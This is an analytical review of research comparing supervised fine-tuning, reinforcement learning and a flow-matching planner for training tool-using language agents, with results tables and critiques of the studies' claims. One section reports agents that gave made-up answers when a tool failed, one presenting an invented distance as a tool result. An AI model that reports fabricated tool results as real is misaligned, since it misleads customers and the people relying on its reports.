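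They also tried examples that included step-by-step reasoning before each answer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column gives the range over three sets of new names, and the last column gives results on a harder puzzle with a larger board and two boxes.

| Training | Original names | New names | Harder puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
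| SFT, varied names, answers only | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed names, with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied names, with reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Varied names solved the renaming problem almost completely, without any change to the loss. They did not help with harder puzzles, which needed examples with reasoning. SFT with both varied names and reasoning examples did better than RL on every measure here. The pattern was similar in the card game, except that RL did better with Llama when the game used five cards instead of four, at 37% compared with 23%.

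This is strong evidence that SFT need not cause reliance on names, but weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. The results include no RL model trained with varied names, so the comparison is between the best form of SFT and a basic form of RL. Llama also reached only 43% on Sokoban after RL training, even with the original names. And the reasoning in the SFT examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had already trained with RL on the same tasks. A developer who followed their method would still need RL, or another source of correct reasoning, to make the examples.

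All these results come from two games. Renaming four moves is much simpler than replacing a shop's tools, which may also change the arguments, results and order of calls. Hammer's results with random function names suggest that varying names also helps with tool schemas, at least when names change.

Work from 2026 has not settled the broader disagreement. MATCH still describes imitating fixed examples as poor preparation for unseen tools. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but tries to reduce that advantage by filtering the SFT data.

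*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that whether SFT generalises depends on the length of training, the data and the ability of the starting model. When models learned from long examples of reasoning, their performance on other kinds of tasks fell at first, then recovered and surpassed that of the starting model. Researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. In Sokoban with fixed names, however, success with new names rose briefly and then fell to zero. A developer can find out which pattern applies by testing several saved versions of the model on renamed tools during training.

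## Choosing between supervised and reinforcement training

Two studies from 2026 trained tool-using models with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), and their results seem to conflict. Lv and colleagues found that an RL-trained agent coped much better with altered tools. Laskar and colleagues found that SFT was usually better on familiar datasets and that RL was only slightly better on unfamiliar ones. A third study, which used RL alone, found large gains in the environment where an agent had trained and small gains elsewhere. The three studies trained their models differently and changed different things for the test, which can account for much of the conflict.

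### Twelve tools, altered one at a time

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lv and colleagues tested models in their OpenAgent setting, which has 12 tools for places in Beijing. One tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and others return districts, distances or ticket prices. Answering a question can take up to six tool calls. The names and phone numbers are random strings, so a model can't answer from memory.

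Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning (GRPO). SFT ran for 800 steps and updated all the model's weights. In RL, the agent called the tools itself, and 80% of its reward depended on the final answer and 20% on correct formatting. Both agents then answered 880 questions about places absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

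| What the test changed | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A tool has a synonymous name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| A tool has a random name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| The description forbids a familiar tool | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| An error message names another tool to use | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| An error message gives a new value to use | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
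| A tool returns an empty result | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| The request contains irrelevant detail | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Medical tools replace all 12 | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| The dependencies between tools are reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The six rows from synonymous names to empty results are averages of three tests, which altered the distance tool, the coordinates tool and the adult-price tool in turn. Each test used all 880 questions, including those that didn't need the altered tool, so both agents must have failed more often on the questions that needed it.

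Changing names lowered the RL agent's score less than the SFT agent's. A synonymous name lowered the RL agent's score by about 1 point and the SFT agent's by 4, while a random name lowered them by 5 and 17 points. Both agents handled simple format changes. When the field that holds a call's arguments was renamed, the RL agent scored 92.4% and the SFT agent 81.6%. When the tools returned unstructured text instead of JSON, they scored 90.5% and 82.2%.

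The difference between RL and SFT was larger when an error message contained instructions, such as `get_order` in the shop example returning "unavailable, use `fetch_purchase`". In a control test where the replacement tools were listed but nothing failed, RL scored 89.2% and SFT scored 81.8%. When the agents had to follow the message, RL scored almost the same, but SFT dropped to 57.3%. In one recorded case, the distance tool returned a message that it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The RL agent repeated the call with mode 3. The SFT agent mentioned the message, invented an explanation of mode 3, and looked up an irrelevant phone number.

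RL did worse than SFT when the requests contained irrelevant detail. Its score fell 30 points, to 14 points below SFT's. It also did slightly worse when the requests were vaguer, scoring 74.8% to SFT's 78.3%. These results may matter more to the shop than the ones with random tool names, because customers often write long, rambling messages and few companies would give a tool a random name like `Tool_c3d8`.

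Reversing the dependencies cut both the SFT and RL agents' scores by more than half. With 880 questions, the 4-point gap between them is too small to favour RL. The gap also depended on when training stopped, because the SFT agent had scored only 15.1% after 600 steps. It is also uncertain how far the SFT agent's score fell, since the paper's summary table gives a smaller drop than its detailed results.

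### Questions with no answer

Some of Lv and colleagues' tests had no solution, and the agent should have declined, either because the request lacked a necessary fact or because a tool failed and there was no alternative. After a fatal error, the SFT agent declined 0.2% of the time and the untrained model 12.2%. The RL agent declined more readily in the published examples, but Lv and colleagues say its ability to refuse was also limited.

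The two agents tended to fail in different ways. When the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had returned it. In one of its failures, the RL agent wrote that the tool was unavailable, then gave an assumed distance of 10,000 metres as its answer. A shop might catch the second kind of error by checking the agent's intermediate text, but either error would give the customer a made-up answer.

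### How much the tests say about reading descriptions

For a forbidden tool, Lv and colleagues report that SFT lost 50.4% of its normal score and the untrained model lost 29.8% of its own. In percentage points, SFT fell by 41.5, compared with only 8.8 for the untrained model, whose normal score was already low.

Relative losses are a fairer measure of whether training made the model more dependent on names. Averaged over the three forbidden tools, the untrained model kept 71% of its normal score, the SFT model 61% and the RL model 75%. SFT therefore made the model more likely to trust a familiar name over the tool's description. But with random names, the untrained model kept 76% of its score, the SFT model 79% and the RL model 94%, so that test shows no sign that SFT increased dependence on names.

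The evidence is mixed for Lv and colleagues' further claim that models become more brittle with longer training. With random names, SFT's accuracy rose from 48.6% after 200 steps to 65.2% after 800, and the share of its normal score that it kept also rose. RL became less adaptable in one case, when the distance tool required a new value. Its accuracy there fell from 78.5% after 160 steps to 68.5% after 280, even though its accuracy with unaltered tools was still rising.

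To explain RL's advantage, they propose that penalties for wrong calls push an RL agent to read what each tool does, while an SFT agent relies on tool names. They also suggest that SFT agents learn to treat every result as confirmation, because the results in their training data never contradict the plan. RL agents have to respond to errors to earn a reward, though they may also guess because the reward is designed as if every question had an answer.

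These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them from a simpler one, which is that the RL agent saw error codes during training while the SFT examples contained only successful calls. SFT might do much better with more varied examples. Lv and colleagues propose adding such examples as a remedy for SFT, which supports this.

Two further results make it less likely that the findings are specific to one artificial sandbox. Lv and colleagues replaced their distance tool with Amap's live driving-distance service, retrained both agents, and saw the same general pattern. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote the interfaces of 16 other environments without changing the tasks or their results. They found that SFT on trajectories substantially increased agents' reliance on the interface they had trained with.

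### Six model sizes and three datasets

Laskar and colleagues at the communications company Dialpad published a broader comparison in September 2026. They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the public datasets xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive, and also on a mixture with up to 20,000 examples from each. Before splitting the data, they removed near-duplicates, which made up 58.5% of Glaive. They tested every model on 1,000 held-out examples from each dataset, using exact match on whole calls.

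For SFT they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*,

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. Laskar and colleagues set *r* to 32 and *α* to 64. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, while the matching *A* and *B* have about 262,000 between them, or 1.6% as many. Training can therefore change the model only in limited ways.

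The table shows exact match in per cent, averaged over the six sizes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| xLAM | ToolACE | 26.0 | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| xLAM | Glaive | 44.1 | 42.5 | 44.4 |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| ToolACE | Glaive | 44.1 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
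| Glaive | ToolACE | 26.0 | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| Mixture | xLAM | 73.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| Mixture | ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| Mixture | Glaive | 44.1 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, SFT was the best method in 15 of 18 settings and always beat the untrained model. GRPO was best in two settings, and a combined method that used half the data for SFT and the other half for GRPO was best in one. The combined method was also rarely the best elsewhere, but a team with plenty of data wouldn't have to halve its data.

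Laskar and colleagues count 54 settings in which the training and test datasets differ. GRPO was best in 29, SFT in 19 and the combined method in 6. GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point. However, in 18 of these settings the models were trained on the mixture, which included examples from the test dataset. In the other 36, GRPO was best in 25 and led SFT by 1.4 points on average.

Neither method was clearly better than no training in those 36 settings. The untrained models averaged 47.9%, GRPO 47.3% and SFT 45.9%. Training on one dataset made the models better at that dataset and, on average, slightly worse at the others.

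### How each method can collapse

The averages don't show that each method sometimes lowered scores sharply. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.6% on xLAM before training. GRPO on ToolACE reduced its score to 41.4%, while SFT on the same data left it at 75.5%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started at 66.0% and fell to 45.5% after SFT on Glaive, while GRPO on Glaive raised it to 70.9%. A developer who saw only one of these cases could easily draw the wrong conclusion about both methods.

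SFT's failures with Glaive became milder as the models grew. On xLAM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 25 points, the 14-billion-parameter model lost only 1, and the largest model gained 2. GRPO's failures with ToolACE showed no such trend, affecting the models with 0.6, 4 and 32 billion parameters but not those with 1.7, 8 or 14 billion. This pattern suggests that some training runs went wrong. Repeating them with different random seeds would help to test this, but Laskar and colleagues report no such repeats.

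This one combination of datasets is also the main reason the methods' overall results are so close. When trained on ToolACE and tested on xLAM, GRPO averaged 12.7 points less than SFT, but it led by 4.3 points over the other 30 settings without the mixture. Excluding the worst case after seeing the results would overstate GRPO's performance, however, because a developer could not have known in advance which runs would fail.

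### More than the tools changes between datasets

We can't tell how a model handles unseen tools by moving it from Glaive to xLAM, because the datasets also differ in their tasks.

| Share of training examples | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns of conversation | 0% | 4.5% | 92.6% |
| Several calls at once | 54.2% | 17.2% | 0% |
| No call needed | 0% | 56.1% | 73.3% |

None of Glaive's training examples need several calls at once, but more than half of xLAM's do. If a model trained on Glaive makes the first call correctly and then stops, exact match counts the whole answer as wrong, even though the failure would have nothing to do with unfamiliar schemas. In the shop, such a model would handle "Has order 1042 shipped?" but look up only one order when a customer asks about two.

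GRPO may also have failed because models learned from these datasets to make no call at all. That can't be the full explanation, because Glaive has more examples without calls than ToolACE, yet GRPO models trained on Glaive did well on xLAM. Laskar and colleagues don't sort the test examples by whether their tools appeared in the training data, so some of the tools in the "transfer" tests may have been familiar.

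Mixing the datasets reduced most of these problems. Both methods then did nearly as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone, and their average scores stayed within about a point of each other. Judging by these results, a team that already has several sources of examples would gain more from combining them than from choosing between SFT and GRPO.

### Moving to a new environment

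In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL training transfers between whole environments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five simulated environments, and then tested each agent on tasks in all five. They did not train any agents with SFT, so their results can't show whether SFT or RL transfers better.

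The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's gains over its untrained version, in percentage points.

| Training environment | Task | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy products | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | Answer questions using a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | Make items in a Minecraft-style game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | Do household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
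| BabyAI | Find objects in a grid of rooms | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, and the smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Memorisation of individual tasks does not explain this gap, because when Xi and colleagues trained the larger model with RL only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Its skills carried over well to harder tasks with the same actions and feedback, but much less well when the actions and feedback changed.

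*Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* describes transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" in its March version and "unstable" in its ICML version. "Unstable" fits the results better, because some combinations of training and test environments worked very well. Training on SearchQA, which involves using a search engine, raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The agent had been pasting the customer's whole instruction into the search bar, but after training it picked out the key details and searched for those.

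Training on BabyAI instead lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues argue that the score fell because the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's action interface, which lists the valid actions at every step. WebShop gives no such list, so the agent has to write a valid search or click itself. Transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA was poor, which they attribute to strict checking and unhelpful feedback. ALFWorld, for instance, answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

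Their own results cast some doubt on the explanation for BabyAI, because the smaller model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Liu and Sjoqvist tested the explanation in a course project at Stanford University, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI twice, once with a list of valid actions at every step and once with only a few fixed examples. Success on BabyAI rose by about 5 points in both cases, and success on ALFWorld stayed at 1.3%. When they removed the list from the BabyAI test, the agent trained with it scored 27.3%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model, so the agent did not depend entirely on the list.

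This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it. The project tested only the smaller model, which had not shown the drop on WebShop, and it did not use WebShop. A score of 1.3% on ALFWorld is one success in 80 games, so there was almost no room for a harmful effect to appear. Liu and Sjoqvist conclude that the training tasks matter more than the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* also points to the tasks, finding that transfer correlates strongly with how much information an environment gives the agent to process and how much planning it requires.

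Xi and colleagues also trained agents in two environments, one after the other. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. This is encouraging for a team that wants to add a second group of tools later. However, the losses were larger in some orders. For example, training on SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

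### Why the results differ

The three studies used the same family of models and the same RL method, but little else was the same.

| | Lv and colleagues | Laskar and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All weights | LoRA | None |
| RL | Whole tasks, with results from the tools | Calls compared with reference answers | Whole tasks, with results from the environment |
| Training tools | The same 12 throughout | Thousands | One fixed set of actions per environment |
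| Main changes in the test | Names, descriptions, feedback or dependencies | The dataset | The environment |

LoRA may explain why SFT did so much better in one study than in the other. Laskar and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of their 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows exact match scores in per cent when training and test examples come from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Untrained | SFT, all weights | GRPO | SFT with LoRA |
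|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 47.6 |

On all three datasets, GRPO did better than SFT when SFT updated all the weights, but worse when SFT used LoRA. In OpenAgent, where SFT updated all the weights, RL was also ahead with unaltered tools. Lv and colleagues might have found a smaller difference if they had used LoRA.

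Laskar and colleagues suggest that LoRA better preserves the model's existing knowledge of tool use. This fits the earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that models forget more as their behaviour moves further from where it started. But the LoRA comparison covers only one model size and one learning rate for each kind of SFT, and it doesn't test transfer between datasets.

The training data also differed in a way that should make SFT look worse in OpenAgent. Every OpenAgent training prompt described the same 12 tools, while the tools in xLAM vary from one example to the next. The fixed set of tools is similar to the fixed move names that made SFT fail in Sokoban.

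RL probably also helped more in OpenAgent because the agent could make a bad call, see the error and try again. Laskar and colleagues' models got no such practice. This might partly explain why RL's lead was large with redirected calls and small between datasets.

The size of the change doesn't predict how well an agent will do. Lv and colleagues' RL agent scored 87.8% with the medical tools, whose dependencies matched the original ones, but only 43.6% when the dependencies were reversed. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, both the subject and the sequence of actions changed, so small average gains are to be expected.

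None of the studies varied these features one at a time, so they can't show how much each contributed. Comparing supervised and reinforcement training on the same varied tools, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for each, would answer much of the question.

### What speaks for each choice

SFT with LoRA is the better first choice for a team that has reliable examples and expects its tools to stay much the same. It improved on the untrained model in all 18 of Laskar and colleagues' tests on familiar datasets, and it needs much less compute per example than GRPO. It is also the better choice if the team cannot safely let an agent learn by trial and error. The examples should include different tool names, failed calls and requests that need no call, since both studies suggest that SFT agents perform poorly on cases missing from their examples.

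RL is worth its extra cost if the shop can give the agent a test copy of its order system, where a mistaken cancellation does no harm. The case is strongest when providers often rename tools or return errors that explain what to do next. The shop should still test the agent with long and vague requests, where OpenAgent's RL agent did worse than its SFT agent. It should also compare several saved versions and repeat the training if it can, because one GRPO run in Laskar and colleagues' study lowered a model's score on another dataset by 35 points.

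Training an agent with either method, as tested here, is not a good reason to trust it with reversed dependencies or impossible requests. If `cancel_order` starts to require a code from a new tool, the shop should test that sequence before customers use it. If `get_order` fails and there is no alternative, the application can block any answer about the order's status instead of relying on the model to decline.

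The shop should also include the untrained model in every comparison. All three studies used fairly small models that are no longer among the best, and a stronger model may need no training to use the shop's tools. Even with these models, training on one dataset lowered the average score on the others. If most of the agent's future tools will be unlike its training examples, leaving the model untrained may be safest.

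## Checking the claim that retrieval hints and reinforcement learning degrade

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published a result that seems to favour a new kind of planner, FlowAgent, over both retrieval and RL. On tools held out of training, FlowAgent planned with 78% accuracy, compared with 60% for an agent with retrieval hints and 58% for one trained with RL. They inferred that hints no longer fit the task when the schemas are new, and that RL that adjusts the choice of one tool at a time, which they call discrete policy optimisation, overfits to familiar tools.

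The experiment doesn't show that either retrieval hints or reinforcement learning (RL) got worse on unseen tools, and the text of a later revision leaves out both inferences. Both are still plausible, since agents do copy outdated cases and RL can reward habit.

### How FlowAgent plans

Like PEARL, FlowAgent has a planner and an executor. The executor is an ordinary language model that writes the calls. Before each call, the planner receives the request, the calls and results so far, and the current list of tools. It represents each tool as a vector computed from the tool's description and usage constraints. It then generates a path through this vector space, with one point for each remaining step. In the shop, the path for order 1042 should have one point near `get_order` and the next near `cancel_order`.

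The planner draws the path by flow matching, a technique in which a network learns which way to move from any position:

d**z**/d*s* = *v*(**z**, *s* | *c*),

where **z** is the current position, *c* is the context and *v* is the direction and speed that the network has learned. The variable *s* runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. The path begins at a random position, and the program follows it in 16 small steps.

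The training data come from expert trajectories. A trajectory of *m* steps gives *m* examples, each pairing the steps already taken with all the remaining steps. The target point for a step blends the vector of the correct tool with vectors for the expert's reasoning, the previous result and the position in the plan. After learning to imitate these paths, the planner learns to map points to tools and to recognise when to stop.

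FlowAgent's final training stage uses RL to favour plans with high utility, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra calls and repetition. The executor then receives the plan as structured text, much as another agent would receive a retrieval hint. FlowAgent therefore uses forms of both RL and hints, so its results can't be evidence against either in general.

The agent runs only the first tool in the plan. It then discards the rest, reads the result and plans again.

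For a plan with more than one step, the published formulas place the first point at *s* = 0, where the network has not yet moved the path from its random starting position. Yet this point determines which tool the agent runs, so the agent would choose that tool at random if it followed the formulas. The working program presumably does something else, because random choices could not produce the reported scores. A developer who wants to rebuild FlowAgent should check the released code instead of relying on the formulas.

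### From a point to a tool

FlowAgent gives each tool *t* a probability that falls with its distance from the planned point:

*p*(*t* | **z**) ∝ exp(−‖**z** − **e**ₜ‖² / *ε*),

where **e**ₜ is the tool's vector and *ε*, the temperature, controls how strongly the decoder prefers the nearest tool. Suppose the squared distance is 0.10 to `get_order` and 0.30 to `cancel_order`, and the temperature is 0.1. The two weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.050, so the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 0.5 they would be 60% and 40%.

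The shop can add a tool by embedding its schema, without retraining anything. This is an advantage over systems such as ToolkenGPT, which need a learned token for each tool, but less of one over an ordinary language model, which can also read a new schema in its prompt. Huang and colleagues describe existing methods as treating tools like isolated labels, but that fits ToolkenGPT better than it fits the models in their own comparison.

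The decoder depends on how well the vectors separate similar tools. If *η* is the average distance between a planned point and its target, and *Δ* is the margin by which the right tool is closer to the target than any other, then always choosing the nearest tool gives

probability of a wrong tool ≤ 2*η* / *Δ*.

With *η* = 0.02 and *Δ* = 0.20, the planner chooses wrongly at most 20% of the time. If the shop adds `get_order_archive` and the margin *Δ* shrinks to 0.05, the limit rises to 80%, although the planner has not changed.

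### The scores behind the claim

Huang and colleagues combined four public collections: τ²-bench (customer-service tasks with working databases), GTA (tasks for general-purpose agents), ToolBench and API-Bank. Together they contain 6,865 tasks and 3,930 tool schemas, 599 of which occur only in the test data. These 599 tools appear in neither the agents' training data nor the stored trajectories, but the collections are public, so some of the tools may have appeared in the underlying language models' pretraining data.

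The agent with retrieval hints is the RAG Planning baseline. For the RL baseline, the researchers trained the same executors with Qian and colleagues' ToolRL method.

The table compares two sets of planning accuracy scores: those on the unseen tools, from the first version of the paper, and those for naming the right tool in the main test.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, main test | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen tools | Llama-3.2-3B, main test | Llama-3.2-3B, unseen tools |
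|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowAgent | 77% | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| Retrieval hints | 52% | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| ToolRL | 49% | 58% | 15% | 56% |

In these results, neither retrieval hints nor ToolRL degraded on unseen tools, since neither scored lower on them than on seen tools. Retrieval hints scored 8 points higher on unseen tools with Qwen and the same on both with Llama. ToolRL scored 9 points higher on unseen tools with Qwen and 41 points higher with Llama. With Qwen, FlowAgent's lead over retrieval hints shrank from 25 points on seen tools to 18 on unseen tools, and its lead over ToolRL shrank from 28 to 20.

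The scores also don't show that the baselines improve on unseen tools, because the main test covers only the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, while the 599 unseen tools probably come mostly from the other collections. The paper gives no score for seen tools on matched tasks, and does not report how many decisions the unseen test contained or how many of them were decisions to stop. The scores do support the narrower conclusion that FlowAgent chose tools more accurately than these two baselines on the unseen test.

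The revised paper adds separate scores for three of the collections, which make the result on unseen tools look stranger. With Qwen, all three methods scored higher on the unseen tools than on any of these collections. Retrieval hints, for instance, scored 60% on the unseen tools and at most 58% on a collection. The unseen cases may have been easier.

Only Llama with retrieval hints shows any sign of a drop, scoring 59% on ToolBench, 56% on GTA and 55% on the unseen tools. A gap of 1 to 4 points could easily be due to chance or to a different mix of tasks. ToolRL with Llama scored at most 23% on any collection but 56% on the unseen tools. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern, so these two figures probably measure different things.

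### What the hints could contain

RAG Planning takes its hints from the training data, which doesn't include the 599 held-out tools. When one of those tools is the right answer, the hint can only suggest another tool or stopping. An executor that always followed its hints would be wrong in every such case, but the agent's planning accuracy was 60%.

One explanation is that the executor often chose from the schemas instead of using the hint, which would count against the idea that hints badly mislead the model. Another is that many of the scored decisions did not call for an unseen tool, because the agent should have stopped or used a familiar one. In that case, the 60% would not measure how well the model chooses unseen tools.

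Running the same executor on the same cases without hints could show whether the hints help or harm. In the main test, hints raised the untrained Qwen model's tool score from 13% to 52%, and Llama's from 21% to 55%. On the unseen tools, hints would still be useful if the untrained Qwen model scored 30% without them, but harmful if it scored 70%. The published comparison with FlowAgent is compatible with either result.

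The text of the revised paper gives scores on unseen tools only for FlowAgent. Its introduction still lists poor generalisation to unseen tools as a weakness of existing methods. The paper also still concludes from the main test that FlowAgent offers "better state conditioning" than retrieval hints or discrete policy optimisation, although the comparison just before that conclusion is only with SFT.

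### What the main test measures

The main test has 140 cases, 77 from retail and 63 from telecom. Huang and colleagues call them trajectories but score each one as a single decision. The agent succeeds if it names the right tool and writes a call that runs, or if it correctly stops. In a retail case, looking up the wrong order, such as W-1024 instead of W-1042, would still count as a success. The scores therefore don't show how often an agent would complete a customer's whole request.

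The counts below are the published success rates multiplied by the number of cases. For methods that use a language model, the counts are for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper includes two simple baselines. One always stops, and the other, State Key Majority, apparently looks up the most common next step for each recorded state.

| Method | Telecom (63) | Retail (77) | Total (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0 | 17 | 17 |
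| Always stop | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| ToolRL | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Retrieval hints | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| State lookup | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| SFT | 63 | 29 | 92 |
| FlowAgent | 63 | 44 | 107 |

SFT succeeded in 66% of cases overall, compared with 52% for retrieval hints and 48% for ToolRL. That lead comes entirely from telecom, where SFT made no mistakes. On retail, SFT succeeded in 38% of cases, compared with 49% for retrieval hints and 51% for ToolRL. Retail is the part of the test most like a shop, so the overall scores alone would mislead a shop owner.

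With only 77 retail cases, the 12-point difference between hints and SFT could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a confidence interval of about 16 points either way. With Llama the difference was 19 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

In the telecom cases, the two weaker methods seem to have had trouble deciding when to stop. Retrieval hints succeeded in 35 cases, exactly the number in which the agent should have stopped, and ToolRL succeeded in 28, exactly the number in which it should not have. The paper does not list individual cases, so these matches may be coincidences. But an agent that always stopped too early would produce the first count and one that never stopped would produce the second, and neither fault is related to new schemas.

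The state lookup named the right tool or correctly stopped in 76% of cases, compared with 77% for FlowAgent. It succeeded less often overall because many of its calls did not run. The lookup cannot choose a tool that is missing from its records, yet it nearly matches the best planner at naming tools. High scores on this test therefore mostly reflect recognition of familiar situations and are poor evidence about performance with unfamiliar tools.

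Actions that change the database were the hardest. On retail operations such as returns, exchanges and order changes, FlowAgent succeeded 35% of the time. Success reached only 71% even when the researchers supplied the right tool, so better planning alone would not make these operations reliable.

### Stronger forms of reinforcement learning

The ToolRL baseline may have failed to learn rather than overfitted. With Llama, its success rate in the main test was 14%, compared with 20% for the untrained model and 27% for an agent that always stops. An overfitted model should at least do well on familiar tasks. GRPO also did no better than SFT with Llama in Qian and colleagues' main test, so this training method may work poorly with Llama.

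The reward may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues trained the baseline to maximise rewards for whole trajectories. They do not mention giving partial credit for each call, which had helped in Qian and colleagues' own tests.

The revised paper adds three other methods that use RL or learn from feedback. ToolPlanner learns from feedback on its planned paths, Agent-R1 learns from each transition between states, and AutoTIR has a reward designed for choosing tools. The table shows success rates in the main test.

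| Method | Qwen, all cases | Qwen, retail | Llama, all cases | Llama, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| ToolRL | 48% | 51% | 14% | 12% |
| ToolPlanner | 69% | 54% | 65% | 45% |
| AutoTIR | 69% | 53% | 66% | 48% |
| Agent-R1 | 72% | 55% | 69% | 52% |
| FlowAgent | 76% | 57% | 76% | 56% |

All three added methods choose one tool at a time, and all did better than SFT in every column. With Qwen, Agent-R1 came within 2 points of FlowAgent on retail, a difference of one or two cases. The paper reports no scores on unseen tools for any of the three. The claim about discrete policy optimisation is therefore based on only one method, the weakest of the four.

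ToolRL improved with larger models. On retail, it succeeded in 56% of cases with Qwen2.5-14B and 61% with Qwen2.5-32B, while SFT succeeded in 43% and 49%. ToolRL also beat SFT with Llama-3.1-70B but was slightly behind it with Llama-3.1-8B. FlowAgent still beat the better of the two by about 6 to 19 points with all four models. The failure with the small Llama model is therefore weak evidence of how RL performs with larger models.

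### The bound on unseen tools

FlowAgent's abstract promises a proof that the method "fundamentally guarantees robust generalization". The theorem behind this promise is much more modest. For each unseen tool, it takes the most similar training tool as a stand-in, or proxy, and shows that

error on unseen tools ≤ error on proxies + *C* (*δ* + *κ*).

Here *δ* is the largest distance from an unseen tool's vector to the region the training tools occupy, and *κ* is the largest distance from any point in that region to a training tool. The constant *C* limits how quickly errors can grow with distance.

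The proof has three steps.

1. From the unseen tool's vector, move to the nearest point in the training region. This covers a distance of at most *δ*.
2. From there, move to the nearest training tool. This covers at most *κ*, so the unseen tool and its proxy are at most *δ* + *κ* apart.
3. Assume that replacing one tool with another raises the error by at most *C* times the distance between them. The inequality follows at once.

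If a planner fails on 20% of proxy cases, *C* is 1.5, and the two distances add up to 0.10, the planner should fail on at most 35% of cases with unseen tools.

The third step assumes most of what a developer would want to know. Suppose the shop has a tool that cancels one order, and adds another that cancels all of a customer's open orders. Their descriptions are nearly the same, so their vectors might be only 0.05 apart. If the planner's error rate rises from 20% on the first tool to 90% on the second, *C* must be at least 14. For a tool 0.10 away from the first, the upper bound on the error rate would then be at least 160%, which is too high to rule out any error rate.

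The proof doesn't depend on flow matching, continuous paths or planning several steps ahead. Any planner whose error varies smoothly with the embedding satisfies the same inequality, including planners trained with RL or given retrieval hints. The theorem therefore can't explain why FlowAgent should handle unseen tools better than those planners. Huang and colleagues also give no measured values for *C*, *δ* or *κ*, so the bound can't be used to predict a particular score.

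The first version of the theorem left out the error on proxies, so it implied that the error on unseen tools would approach zero as the distances shrank, even for a planner that often failed with familiar tools. The revision corrects this. Its discussion of the theory describes the results as "not universal guarantees", although the abstract still calls them guarantees.

### The best case for FlowAgent

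The strongest evidence for planning the whole path comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues changed what the planner learned to predict but kept the text encoder, executor and test cases the same. With Qwen, ordinary SFT, which predicts the name of the next tool, succeeded in 66% of cases. A planner that predicted the vector of the next tool succeeded in 71%, and FlowAgent, which predicts the whole remaining path, succeeded in 76%. On retail, the three scored 38%, 48% and 57%. A better representation of the next tool therefore doesn't account for the entire gain.

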